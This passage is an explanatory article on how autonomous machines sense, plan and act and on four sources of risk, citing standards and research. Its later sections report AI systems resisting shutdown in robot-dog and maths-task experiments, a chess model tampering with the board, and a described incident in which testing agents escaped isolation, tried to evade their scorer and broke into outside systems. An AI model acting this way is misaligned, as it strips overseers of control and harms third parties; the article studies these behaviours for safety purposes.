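# Rogue agency, operational instability, sensor blindspots and adversarial vulnerability in autonomous systems

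## How autonomous machines sense, decide and act

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Robotaxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots and household robots that follow spoken instructions are all examples. So, in a small way, is a thermostat, which measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing the result a *control loop*. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) bases its definition of the field on this cycle, describing systems that "perceive, model, and act upon the physical world through continuous feedback".

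A robotaxi's loop can go wrong in many more ways than a thermostat's. The machine may pursue an end nobody authorised, its motions may become unstable, its software may never receive information that matters for safety, or an attacker may exploit a weakness. Telling these failures apart requires some knowledge of the loop's parts and how they fit together.

### Where such machines work in late 2026

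Robotaxis have the best figures because California's regulator publishes trip data. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day, and its cars covered 33.3 million miles there from July to September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At the end of October it was operating in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Alphabet's chief executive said Waymo's cars have driven themselves more than 300 million miles in total, according to a Chinese news item (观点新媒体, 2026, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*).

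People still play a part, though they are far from approving each action. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the quarter at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, or about one every 206 miles.

General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding paper of a new nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, reports that companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build them. At least two companies have promised to ship humanoid robots to homes in 2026. Published success rates for the underlying models are around 80 to 90 percent on controlled benchmarks. A household job that required five such tasks, each with an independent 90 percent chance of success, would succeed 59 percent of the time.

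### One loop through a robotaxi

Waymo's *How our cars drive* summarises the loop as "Sense, Solve, Go". Suppose one of the company's cars is driving down a city street at 30 miles an hour when a child runs out from behind a parked van.

An autonomous machine first has to sense its surroundings. Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the company cleared for driverless operation in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026), uses 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of external microphones, with a range of up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). Cameras pick up colour and lettering, so they are the only sensors that can read a traffic light. A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing the echoes. A pulse that hits something 30 metres away returns after 200 billionths of a second. Radar sends out radio waves and can directly measure how fast an object is approaching.

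Perception turns these readings into a description of the street. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a neural network, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, that does this by combining camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces objects, labels for what they are, and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that summarise the scene for later stages. At this stage the system first represents the child as an object with a position and a speed.

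The next stage is planning. Tsui's (2026) diagram in *ML at Waymo* shows another network, the world decoder, which uses the encoder's output to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's own driving actions. Waymo also describes checking these outputs for correctness and safety while the car is driving. In the last stage, low-level control, a controller translates "slow down and keep left" into brake pressure and a steering angle, compares the car's measured speed and heading with the intended ones, and corrects the difference. Motors and brakes carry out its commands. The loop then repeats with new sensor readings, in which the child has moved and the car has slowed.

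A self-driving car's stopping distance depends heavily on how quickly its computer processes sensor data and decides to brake. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels 13.4 metres every second. On a dry road, firm braking that slows it by 7 metres per second every second will stop it in about 13 metres. Each tenth of a second of computing before the brakes engage adds 1.3 metres, and a full second adds 13 metres, which doubles the stopping distance.

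### One loop through a robot that follows instructions

A kitchen robot told to wash a cup runs the same cycle. A survey also titled *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses this example throughout. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on robots, represents each stage as a function, in notation that makes it easy to see what information goes where. The subscript $t$ marks the current moment, and $\le t$ means everything up to now.

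1. Perception, $o_t = P(s_t)$. The true state of the kitchen, $s_t$, goes in and an observation $o_t$ comes out: a camera image, perhaps with an outline drawn round the cup.
2. Planning, $p_t = G(u, o_{\le t})$. A language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, receives the instruction $u$ and the observations so far. It returns a plan: find the cup, grasp it, carry it to the sink, rinse it, put it down.
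3. Policy, $a_t = \Pi(o_{\le t}, p_t)$. This stage turns the current step of the plan into a specific action, such as moving the gripper to a point beside the handle and closing it.
4. Motion control, $c_t = K(a_t, x_t)$. Here $x_t$ is the state of the robot's own body. The controller works out which joint movements will bring the gripper to that point, within the limits of the arm.
5. Execution, $x_{t+1} = E(x_t, c_t)$. The motors turn, the body reaches a new state, and the cycle starts over.

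Messages pass between these stages through middleware, the software that connects a robot's components, and some stages may rely on a remote server.

The actual state of the kitchen, $s_t$, appears only in the first line. Every later stage works from observations, which are incomplete. Gao and colleagues note that an image can give good evidence of a cup's shape while leaving its weight and friction uncertain. They also describe a failed grasp, in which the gripper closes without the cup in it. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for that handle, or the command may have arrived late. These three failures look identical from the outside, and telling them apart requires records from the separate components.

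### Hand-built pipelines and vision-language-action models

For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote each of these stages by hand. Gong and colleagues describe the progression from industrial arms that repeat a fixed movement to robots that compute their movements from explicit mathematical models. The later robots build a map while working out their own position on it, then search the map for a collision-free path. They often use model predictive control, which calculates the best series of commands for the next short stretch of time, carries out only the first part, and recalculates from the new position. Such systems are dependable in tidy surroundings, but their maps contain no information about what objects mean. For example, a planner can steer an arm around a kettle without anything in its map marking the kettle as hot.

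Foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, fill part of that gap. Designers can keep the pipeline and put a language model in the planning stage. A more radical approach replaces both planning and policy with a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements.

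The Physical AI Safety Institute describes one popular method for training a model to control a robot. Developers start with a vision-language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They reassign the tokens that the model uses least to represent movements. For instance, if 256 tokens covered a range of one metre, neighbouring tokens would represent positions about 4 millimetres apart. People then steer a robot by remote control through thousands of tasks, and the developers train the model on recordings of these demonstrations until it outputs tokens that reproduce the movements. The trained model keeps some of the original model's general knowledge, so it may be able to handle a kind of cup that was not in any demonstration.

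A single network is harder for engineers to inspect than a pipeline. A pipeline passes a list of objects from perception to planning, so engineers can check whether a cyclist is on it, but a vision-language-action model has no such list unless its developers add one. However, a pipeline discards any information its designers did not think to pass along, which a single network can retain. Many working systems combine elements of both designs.

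### A large model that plans and a small model that moves

Large models are slow, and the braking figures above show why delay matters. Waymo (2026) reports that vision-language models reason well about unusual scenes but are too slow for real-time control and weak on spatial detail. The company therefore runs two systems in parallel, an arrangement it calls "thinking fast and slow". A sensor fusion encoder handles immediate reactions, while a vision-language model trained with Gemini, Google's large AI model, supplies hints about what a strange scene means. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, finds the slow system close to what rival developers Tesla and Wayve describe. It says the separate fast module makes Waymo's design a hybrid.

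Some robot builders use a similar split, with one model to interpret the instruction and the scene and a separate, smaller network, called an "action expert", attached to it to produce movements.

Suppose the large model issues a new step once a second and the small one sends commands a hundred times a second. Then 99 out of every 100 commands follow a plan that the large model made earlier. The small model can correct the reach by itself if somebody slides the cup ten centimetres along the counter. But if somebody swaps the cup for a glass of the same size, it will probably grasp the glass, and the mistake will go uncorrected at least until the large model next processes the scene. Gao and colleagues accept that slow planning and fast correction can coexist if their outputs stay consistent. They leave the question of when a new observation should override movements already under way as a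 design problem.

Self-driving cars plan and execute their driving on computers inside the vehicle because a connection to a distant data centre adds delay and sometimes drops out. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects other robots to face the same pressure to compute on board.

### Words for things going wrong

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is a defect or disturbance that can make a system go wrong, such as a loose connector behind a camera. An *error* is the incorrect internal state that results, such as when the car's software represents a lane as empty while a cyclist is riding in it. A *failure* is behaviour that departs from what the system should do, such as pulling into that lane. Many faults never cause a failure. For example, if the lidar still detects the cyclist, the software can correct the error before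 the car pulls into the lane. The failure of a component is also a fault in the larger system, so a failed camera is a fault in the car.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. A robotaxi stopped across a railway line is a hazard whether or not a train comes. Hazards can arise even when nothing is broken. For example, a car that is working perfectly can drive onto black ice at a speed that would be safe on dry tarmac.

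The *operational design domain* is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions a system's makers designed it for, such as mapped city streets by day and night but not in snow. Operators expand and restrict this domain over time. Waymo intends its sixth-generation system to handle extreme winter weather, and in 2026 it stopped driving on freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July, as Hubbard notes. A *minimal risk condition* is the fallback state, often a stop, that a system enters when it cannot continue safely. For example, a car that loses its lidar might pull onto the shoulder and switch on its warning lights.

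*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used, as when a network trained on pedestrians in summer clothes has to detect people in long winter coats with their hoods up. It can occur even inside a machine's operational design domain, because people define that domain in terms of roads and weather, while the training data contains only what the cameras happened to record. For example, someone crossing a mapped street in a dinosaur costume on a clear afternoon is within the domain but very likely unlike anything in the training data.

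### Why physical action is harder to take back

Software that acts only on other software works in an environment that people built and can copy. An operator can hold a database change for approval, test it on an exact duplicate, and reverse it if it goes badly. Each of these protections is weaker for machines that act physically, but the difference is one of degree, since some software actions, such as leaking a password, cannot be reversed.

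Reversal is the clearest example, because a machine that drops and breaks a cup cannot undo the damage. Gao and colleagues add that a failed attempt may leave a robot in a position from which it cannot continue its original plan, so even trying again requires a new plan or a person to reset the scene. Human approval can also be too slow. If a reviewer took five seconds over each decision of the car in the earlier example, the car would travel 67 metres before receiving an answer.

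Developers can't make an exact copy of a street for testing, so they use simulations. Waymo (2026) describes billions of miles of virtual driving and a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar images. In one demonstration, the simulation starts from a real event, then continues with generated images as the car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. This lets engineers test events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. But a simulated street contains only what somebody measured or a model predicted. If the simulator gets the glare on wet asphalt wrong, a car can pass every virtual test and still fail on a real rainy night. Recordings of real drives also leave out any object that the sensors missed.

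Stopping can be dangerous for an autonomous machine, although it is the safe response for most software. If a four-rotor drone cuts its motors at 50 metres, it hits the ground in a little over three seconds, at around 110 kilometres an hour ignoring air resistance. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, and it may be carrying a pan of hot oil. A car that stops in the fast lane of a freeway creates a new hazard. The right fallback depends on the situation. The drone should land, the robot should put the pan down first, and the car should find a shoulder. These manoeuvres all need sensors and controllers that still work.

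## The four sources of risk and how to tell them apart

A car can pull onto the shoulder only if its control loop still works. The dangers that arise in this loop fall into four groups: rogue agency, operational instability, sensor blindspots and adversarial vulnerability. This is a working classification, and standards bodies and researchers mostly divide the subject in other ways.

### The loop in symbols

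A small model of the loop makes the definitions exact. It is coarser than the five stages that Gong and colleagues use for robots, and some of the letters mean different things here.

- The state $x_t$ is everything relevant about the machine and its surroundings at time $t$, such as a car's speed and the child on the road ahead.
- The observation $y_t = h(x_t)$ is what sensing and perception extract from that state.
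- The action $u_t = \pi(y_t)$ is the command that planning and control produce from the observation.
- The next state $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ is the result, once the machine and the world have responded.
- The objective $J$ is the score that $\pi$ works towards, such as short journeys with a heavy penalty for collisions. Limits on $u$ go with it, such as a ban on driving through red lights.

A car 2 metres wide is driving in a lane 3.6 metres wide. It crosses a line when the distance $x$ between its centre and the middle of the lane exceeds 0.8 metres. Suppose $x$ starts at 0.4 metres, the camera measures it exactly, and each steering correction removes half of the measured distance. Then $x$ falls to 0.2 metres, 0.1 metres and so on towards zero.

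A system shows *rogue agency* when it competently pursues a goal its operators did not authorise, or goes beyond the limits they authorised, without an attacker causing it. The fault lies in $J$ or in the limits on $u$. Suppose the developers rewarded fast journeys so heavily that the car learned to cut corners by steering for a point 0.9 metres to the left of the middle. The camera and the steering work perfectly, so the car settles at that point, over the line. A car that wanders over the line at random does not show rogue agency, because it is not pursuing anything.

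*Operational instability* is behaviour in which errors grow, oscillate or spread instead of dying out, in one machine or in many. It comes from the combination of $f$ and $\pi$. If each correction is 2.2 times the measured error instead of half of it, the car's position goes from 0.4 metres to −0.48, 0.58, −0.69 and 0.83, and it crosses the line on the fourth correction. The same controller would work well in a car that responded half as strongly to steering, so neither the controller nor the car has to be defective on its own.

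A *sensor blindspot* is a safety-relevant fact that is missing from the system's picture of the world, though no attacker has hidden it. It lies in $h$, which includes both the sensors and the perception software. Suppose the software follows an old lane marking that roadworks have left 0.9 metres to one side. The steering brings the measured error to zero, which puts the car 0.9 metres from the true middle of the lane. Some loss of information is unavoidable. ISO 21448, a standard for driving functions that rely on sensing, describes the scene a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth" (ISO, 2022). Only the losses that matter for safety are blindspots.

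*Adversarial vulnerability* is a weakness that someone can deliberately exploit to cause unsafe behaviour. To describe it, we add an outside input $w$, so that $y = h(x, w)$. Normally $w$ is glare, rain or worn paint, which occur regardless of the harm they do, but an attacker chooses $w$ to cause harm. If an attacker paints a false line 0.9 metres to one side, the car receives the same observation as at the roadworks, but the probability of encountering such a line is different. If misleading lines occur by accident on one stretch of road in 100,000, a car that fails on all of them may still have a good safety record. An attacker can paint one on a bend above a river, where every passing car will encounter it. Attackers can also choose other inputs, such as the instructions a robot receives or the data its developers train it on.

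The corner-cutting policy, the old marking and the false line all leave the car 0.9 metres from the middle, so a bystander could not tell them apart. The car's logs would distinguish the policy from the two misleading lines, because they would show a measured distance of 0.9 metres for the policy and zero for the lines. Telling the old marking from the false line requires evidence from outside the car about who painted the line.

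### The repair test

To find out which source is at work, mend one element, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the danger goes away. For the car over the line, that means four separate trials:

1. Give the policy the objective and limits that the operators intended.
2. Adjust the steering until errors die out.
3. Supply the true distance to the middle of the lane.
4. Replace the opponent's input with an ordinary one.

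Engineers can often run such trials in a simulator, by replaying a recorded drive with one component changed.

Mending an element has to mean restoring it to what the operators intended or could reasonably expect of it, and no further. When a car travelling at a normal 30 miles an hour fails to detect a cyclist, its speed is not the source of the danger, even though a car that never exceeded walking pace would be safe with nearly any blindspot.

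If exactly one repair removes the danger, the repaired element is the source. If any of several repairs removes it, the danger needed all of those causes together, and engineers can make whichever repair is cheapest or most reliable. Sometimes no single repair is enough. If the corner-cutting policy is combined with the old lane marking and both errors shift the car the same way, the car ends up 1.8 metres out, and repairing either one still leaves it 0.9 metres out. If repairing all four elements does not remove the danger, the cause is something other than these four.

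### Hard cases

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a language model that controlled a robot dog and had orders to patrol a room. When a person pressed a button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN" in view of the dog's camera, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. The shutdown conflicted with the model's orders, since it would have stopped the dog from finishing its patrol.

The natural fix is to state which instruction takes priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in an environment that Palisade had introduced. It found that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish its task, and stopped resisting once the prompt said that complying with shutdown took priority. But this fix does not always work. In simulated trials, Palisade found that explicit instructions reduced the dog's resistance but did not eliminate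 it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

These results suggest splitting $J$ into the objective that operators write down and the objective that the trained model acts on. For Gemini, correcting the written objective was enough. For the models whose behaviour persisted, the fault lies in the objective that training produced, and clearer wording will not reliably remove it. Both cases count as rogue agency because nobody authorised the machine to block its own off switch. The definition does not require a drive to survive, nor does it settle whether the person who wrote the orders is to blame.

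Suppose someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and a car travelling at 30 miles an hour brakes hard. This is adversarial vulnerability, because the person chose the input to make the car brake. The danger is a collision from behind. If the driver behind takes a second and a half to react and then brakes equally hard, they need a gap of about 20 metres to avoid hitting the car. Switching off the projector removes the danger, and so does using lidar to check for a solid object.

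ISO gives a very similar example without an attacker, in which an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. That is a blindspot, and the projected pedestrian would also be one if it came from an advertising campaign. The lidar check helps in all these cases. Intent affects how long the repair will last, because an attacker, unlike an advertiser, may look for an object that passes the check.

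Suppose someone jams satellite navigation signals to stop one drone, and another drone nearby drifts into a building. The person jamming the signals acted deliberately, but not against the drone that crashed. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat, and its analysis concerns people with malicious intent, so it is unclear whether the second drone's crash counts as the result of an attack.

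The crash was due to a blindspot, since the drone lost track of its position without anyone trying to make that happen. A second way of finding its position, such as matching camera images to a map, would have saved it. But the drone's dependence on a signal that anyone can jam is also an adversarial vulnerability, even if nobody has yet exploited it on purpose. The camera would need further testing against an opponent who knew about it and could try to blind it as well.

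A robotaxi fleet can halt when traffic lights fail. Waymo's cars had trouble of this kind during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis reach dark traffic lights at once, and each one stops and requests confirmation from remote staff. If 50 people each handle two requests a minute, the last car waits ten minutes. Meanwhile, the stopped cars block others, which then send more requests.

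Better perception would not help, because every car has correctly detected that the light is dark. The objective is also sound, since the operators want caution at a dark junction. The danger goes away if cars can proceed without asking or if the staff can keep up with the requests, so the source is instability. It shows only when $x$ includes the whole fleet and the queue of requests. Anyone applying the repair test must therefore first decide how much of the world to count as the system.

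### How three automotive standards divide the same ground

The car industry splits these dangers among three standards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) belongs to the ISO 26262 series, which deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* explicitly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing in it is broken.

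ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers two kinds of "functional insufficiencies". The specification may be incomplete, for example because it omits an uncommon road sign, or the technology may fall short, for example because a sensor's range is too limited. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

Suppose a car fails to register a cyclist because its camera shows nothing useful. If a connector has come loose, the case belongs to ISO 26262. If the camera is in perfect order but the sun is low, it belongs to ISO 21448, and if somebody is shining a laser into the lens, to ISO/SAE 21434. The standards do not use the terms for the four sources, but a rough match is possible:

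| Source | Closest standard |
|---|---|
| Rogue agency | ISO 21448, as an incomplete specification or a weakness in an AI algorithm |
| Operational instability | ISO 26262 if a malfunction causes it; ISO 21448 if the design is inadequate |
| Sensor blindspot | ISO 26262 for a broken sensor; ISO 21448 for a working one that falls short |
| Adversarial vulnerability | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. ISO 21448 acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, which would bring them under ISO 26262, but it treats the two separately because they need different measures. Engineers can find a loose connector by monitoring the circuit, but they have to search for the situations in which a working camera performs inadequately.

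Rogue agency fits this division least well. In its introduction, the closest ISO 21448 comes to it is a mention of unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm. Completing an incomplete specification would do little about a model that disregards explicit instructions, as some of Schlatter's models did. All three standards also apply only to road vehicles, so they don't cover a delivery drone or a kitchen robot. The division may change, since ISO marked the ISO 26262 vocabulary for revision in July 2024 and ISO 21448 in October 2025.

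### Sorting by origin, layer, harm or intent

*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides weaknesses into external ones, internal ones, and combinations of the two. Attackers and changing surroundings are external, while sensor failures, worn parts and software flaws are internal. This division is easy to apply, but it groups fog with saboteurs, even though only saboteurs will adapt to a defence. It also separates a car camera blinded by fog from one that has failed, even though the car lacks the same information in both cases.

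Other surveys classify risks by part of the system. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses five layers of capability, from perception through cognition, planning and physical interaction to agents with memory and tools. Each layer gives attackers something new to target. Gong and colleagues use the foundation model, the robot's own pipeline, the supporting infrastructure and the effects on society. They classify each risk by where it enters the system rather than where the harm appears, so a model poisoned by an attacker during training belongs to the model layer even if the result is a violent arm movement. The repair test works similarly. An engineer can use the layer to find the right component, but can't tell from the layer alone whether an attacker is involved.

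For lawmakers, the kind of harm may matter more than its source. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes physical, informational, economic and social risks, and divides physical harm into purposeful and accidental. The accidental category contains misspecified goals, misaligned behaviour and hardware malfunctions, which would each need a different repair.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. It classifies their causes by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. This scheme separates attacks from accidents well, but it would usually put sensor blindspots and operational instability in the same category, as unintended results of an AI system's actions after deployment. Slattery and colleagues also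 found that only 7 percent of the frameworks covered risks from multiple interacting AI systems, so a halted fleet would be easy to overlook.

### The objection that the four overlap

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that many failures come from mismatches across the whole loop of perception, planning and control. Small errors in perception can grow as they pass through the later stages, and a series of actions that are each safe can add up to an unsafe result. If they are right, looking for a single broken element may be a mistake.

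The list sorts causes, and an accident can have several. ISO 21448 uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses in other elements. ISO also describes a highway driving system that computes a wrong path while the driver is inattentive and the driver-monitoring camera fails to notice. Harm requires all three, so under the repair test there would be three places to intervene. Slattery and colleagues had the same difficulty on a larger scale, and put 21 percent of the risks they coded into an "other" category, for causes that were ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI.

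The objection applies more strongly to the instruction to hold the rest fixed. A vision-language-action model has no separate $h$ and $\pi$, so developers cannot replace its perception and leave its decision-making unchanged. They can still change its inputs, for example by removing the glare from a recorded image, and see whether the action changes. This is weaker evidence, because the edit may also change the image in ways they did not intend. For systems like these, the test may only narrow the possibilities.

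### What the list leaves out

Human operators fit into the model if $h$ and $\pi$ include them. A remote assistant who receives a video image late has a blindspot in the same sense as a car. But people also get bored and tired, and engineers can't restore them to a specification. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) makes this point about the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's safety depended on an operator's constant attention, but the operator was looking away from the road for 34 percent of the time the car was moving.

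Owners can also misuse a machine without meaning any harm. ISO's example is a driver who activates a highway function in a city, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign. Either the car lacks the information that it is outside its operational design domain, which is a blindspot, or its designers set no limit to keep the function off in cities. An owner who does mean harm and tricks a robot into causing it is an attacker like any other. The four sources don't cover the case where the rightful operator orders something harmful and the machine obeys as designed, because nothing in the loop needs fixing and the remedy is legal.

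Organisations are the most serious omission. Macrae analysed 48 reports on the Uber crash and identified five types of cause:

- structural, in how the parts of the system depend on one another;
- organisational, in how people supervise and manage it;
- technological, in what the equipment can and cannot do;
- epistemic, in what people know about it;
- cultural, in the values and habits around it.

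The car's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and lost the history of her movements each time. The repair test would find that blindspot. It would not reveal that Uber had no safety management system, or that the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. The best reply to this objection is that companies cause accidents through the elements of the loop when they set objectives, buy sensors and assign people. The repair test identifies what failed on the road, and an account like Macrae's explains why the fault existed and why nobody had fixed it. A company that fixes only the technical fault will probably have another accident with a different technical cause. Hazard analysis of control structures is meant to cover both technical and organizational causes by treating managers and regulators as controllers too.

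Mechanical faults change $f$. A car with worn brakes slows less than its controller predicts. If the system doesn't measure the wear, it has a blindspot, and if its corrections then overshoot, it has become unstable. But a wheel can come off without warning even when the sensing, control and objective are all as good as anyone could reasonably expect. The four sources don't cover this kind of ordinary mechanical failure. Xing and colleagues, however, include such failures, citing malfunctions of the Da Vinci surgical robot that forced surgeons to switch to open surgery.

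The list is most useful for choosing repairs and tests. More ordinary driving will gradually expose blindspots, starting with the common ones, but it reveals little about what a determined attacker could do. A better camera does not correct a bad objective, and a proof that steering errors die out does not show that the car is heading for the right place.

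## Rogue agency: machines that pursue ends nobody authorised

The corner-cutting car in the last section drove 0.9 metres too far to the left because its developers had rewarded fast journeys too heavily. It could do this without malice or consciousness, and rogue agency requires neither. A chess program also lacks both, but it makes sense to describe it as playing to win because that description predicts its moves. If its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. Likewise, a robot is pursuing an end, in the sense used here, if it finds a new route to the same result when something gets in its way.

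A machine can come to pursue unauthorised ends in at least three ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing. Training may produce a goal that goes wrong in new situations. Or a machine with an acceptable goal may resist being stopped, because it can't finish its task if it is switched off.

### A reward that pays for the wrong thing

Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot by trial and error, giving it 5 points for each room where its camera detects no dirt. Cleaning a room takes 10 minutes, so the robot can earn 30 points an hour by cleaning. Hiding the dirt under a rug takes 2 minutes, so it can earn 150 points an hour by hiding dirt instead. Trial and error reinforces whatever scores best, so with enough training the robot will probably learn to hide dirt, although nobody told it to.

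Researchers call this *reward misspecification*, meaning that the score developers wrote down differs from the result they wanted. Raising the reward to 10 points a room does not help, because cleaning then earns 60 points an hour and hiding earns 300. Spot checks can help, but only if the penalty is large. Suppose the reward is 5 points a room, and a person looks under the rug in one room out of ten and deducts $F$ points for any dirt there. Hiding then earns an average of $30 \times (5 - 0.1F)$ points an hour, which is less than the 30 points earned by cleaning only when $F$ is more than 40. With a penalty of 20 points, four times the reward, hiding still earns 90 points an hour.

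A better camera would stop this particular trick, but the real fault is in the scoring rather than a sensor blindspot. The camera was good enough for rooms in which nobody was hiding dirt. As long as the score depends on the camera's report, training will favour any easier way to get the same report, such as pointing the camera at the clean half of the room.

Language models have done similar things when people gave them goals in words. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 model played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The model tried to win by tampering with the board or disabling its opponent. Palisade later found a larger effect with o3, a newer model.

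*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a much bigger incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, set up their own message board, reached the open internet and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. Seven hundred of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Outside investigators concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Like the cleaning robot, these software agents put their effort into the measurement instead of the job it was meant to measure.

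### A goal that fits only the training

Suppose a company trains a robot to carry dirty plates to the sink, and awards points only when a plate gets there. In every training kitchen, the sink is under a window. Taking plates to the sink and taking them to the window therefore earn the same points, so the robot could learn either goal. If it has learned to take plates to the window, then in a kitchen with the sink on an inside wall, it will carry a plate smoothly to the window and release it there.

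This is *goal misgeneralisation*. The reward was correct, and the robot would have earned nothing for the broken plate. Testing it in a kitchen with the sink somewhere else would expose the problem, because its score would collapse. Adding test rooms would not expose the cleaning robot this way, since its score stays high in any room with a rug.

It is hard to know how often training produces the wrong goal. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a pessimistic argument in 2023 about one important case, which is whether a trained agent will shut down in a situation it has never met. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

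1. Training constrains the reward function that an agent learns only in the states it visited. Among all the functions that fit the training, each is equally likely.
2. Take any of these functions that makes shutting down the best choice in the new situation. Swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other unvisited state, one that the agent could keep returning to.
3. The new function fits the training equally well. If the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, shutting down is no longer its best choice.
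4. With nine such states to swap, each function that favours shutdown has nine equally likely counterparts that do not. The agent then shuts down at most one time in ten.

Thorstad rejects the first step. If it were true, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely than chance to leave an unattended albino snake alone. In practice, trained networks learn general features, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases. This objection seems right, and it is enough to reject the one-in-ten figure. Researchers still have to measure how well any particular limit will carry over from training.

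*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave seven leading models harmful instructions, first as text and then with each model controlling a simulated two-armed robot. The models refused 73 percent of the requests in text, but only 18 to 25 percent when they controlled the robot, even though the researchers told them what the objects were. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused on the real robot. Misuse through harmful instructions is a matter of adversarial vulnerability, but the result also bears on generalisation, because a limit the models had learned in text mostly failed to carry over to movement. In some transcripts the model missed the hazard, and in others it recognised the hazard and acted anyway.

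### Why stopping gets in the way

Even a machine with a sensible goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, without anyone programming it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the cleaning robot cleans properly and earns 30 points an hour, and someone who switches it off usually leaves it off for two hours, so that each stop loses it 60 points. If blocking the switch takes one minute of working time, or half a point, then blocking raises the robot's expected score whenever the chance of a stop is more than 1 in 120.

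The calculation holds only if the machine's score ignores what the owner thinks about the off switch being blocked. Thorstad argues more generally that a machine may have several goals, and that respect for what people want could outweigh the gain from staying on. Whether it does in current systems has to be tested by experiment.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports the main physical experiment so far. A language model controlling a robot dog interfered with shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent is consistent with 3 in 10, so the results don't show that the physical dog behaved differently from the simulated one.

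Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models as software agents in more than 100,000 trials. Each model worked through a list of simple maths problems and learned partway through that its machine would shut down when it asked for the next problem. According to Thorstad's summary of the results, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials when given no instruction about it. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of trials when told that the instruction took priority over all others.

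The worst result under an explicit instruction was the 97 percent given in the previous section, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 96 to 98 percent. Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for robots, because a manufacturer would naturally put a rule about stopping in the system prompt.

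### Ambiguous orders or a drive to finish

Google DeepMind's researchers mainly blamed the instructions given to the model. In their version of the maths test, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately triggered the shutdown in 7 percent of 1,000 episodes. Warning it to comply raised this to 84 percent, and telling it that shutdown had top priority raised it to 100 percent. The measure was strict, because a model that looked around before complying counted as a failure.

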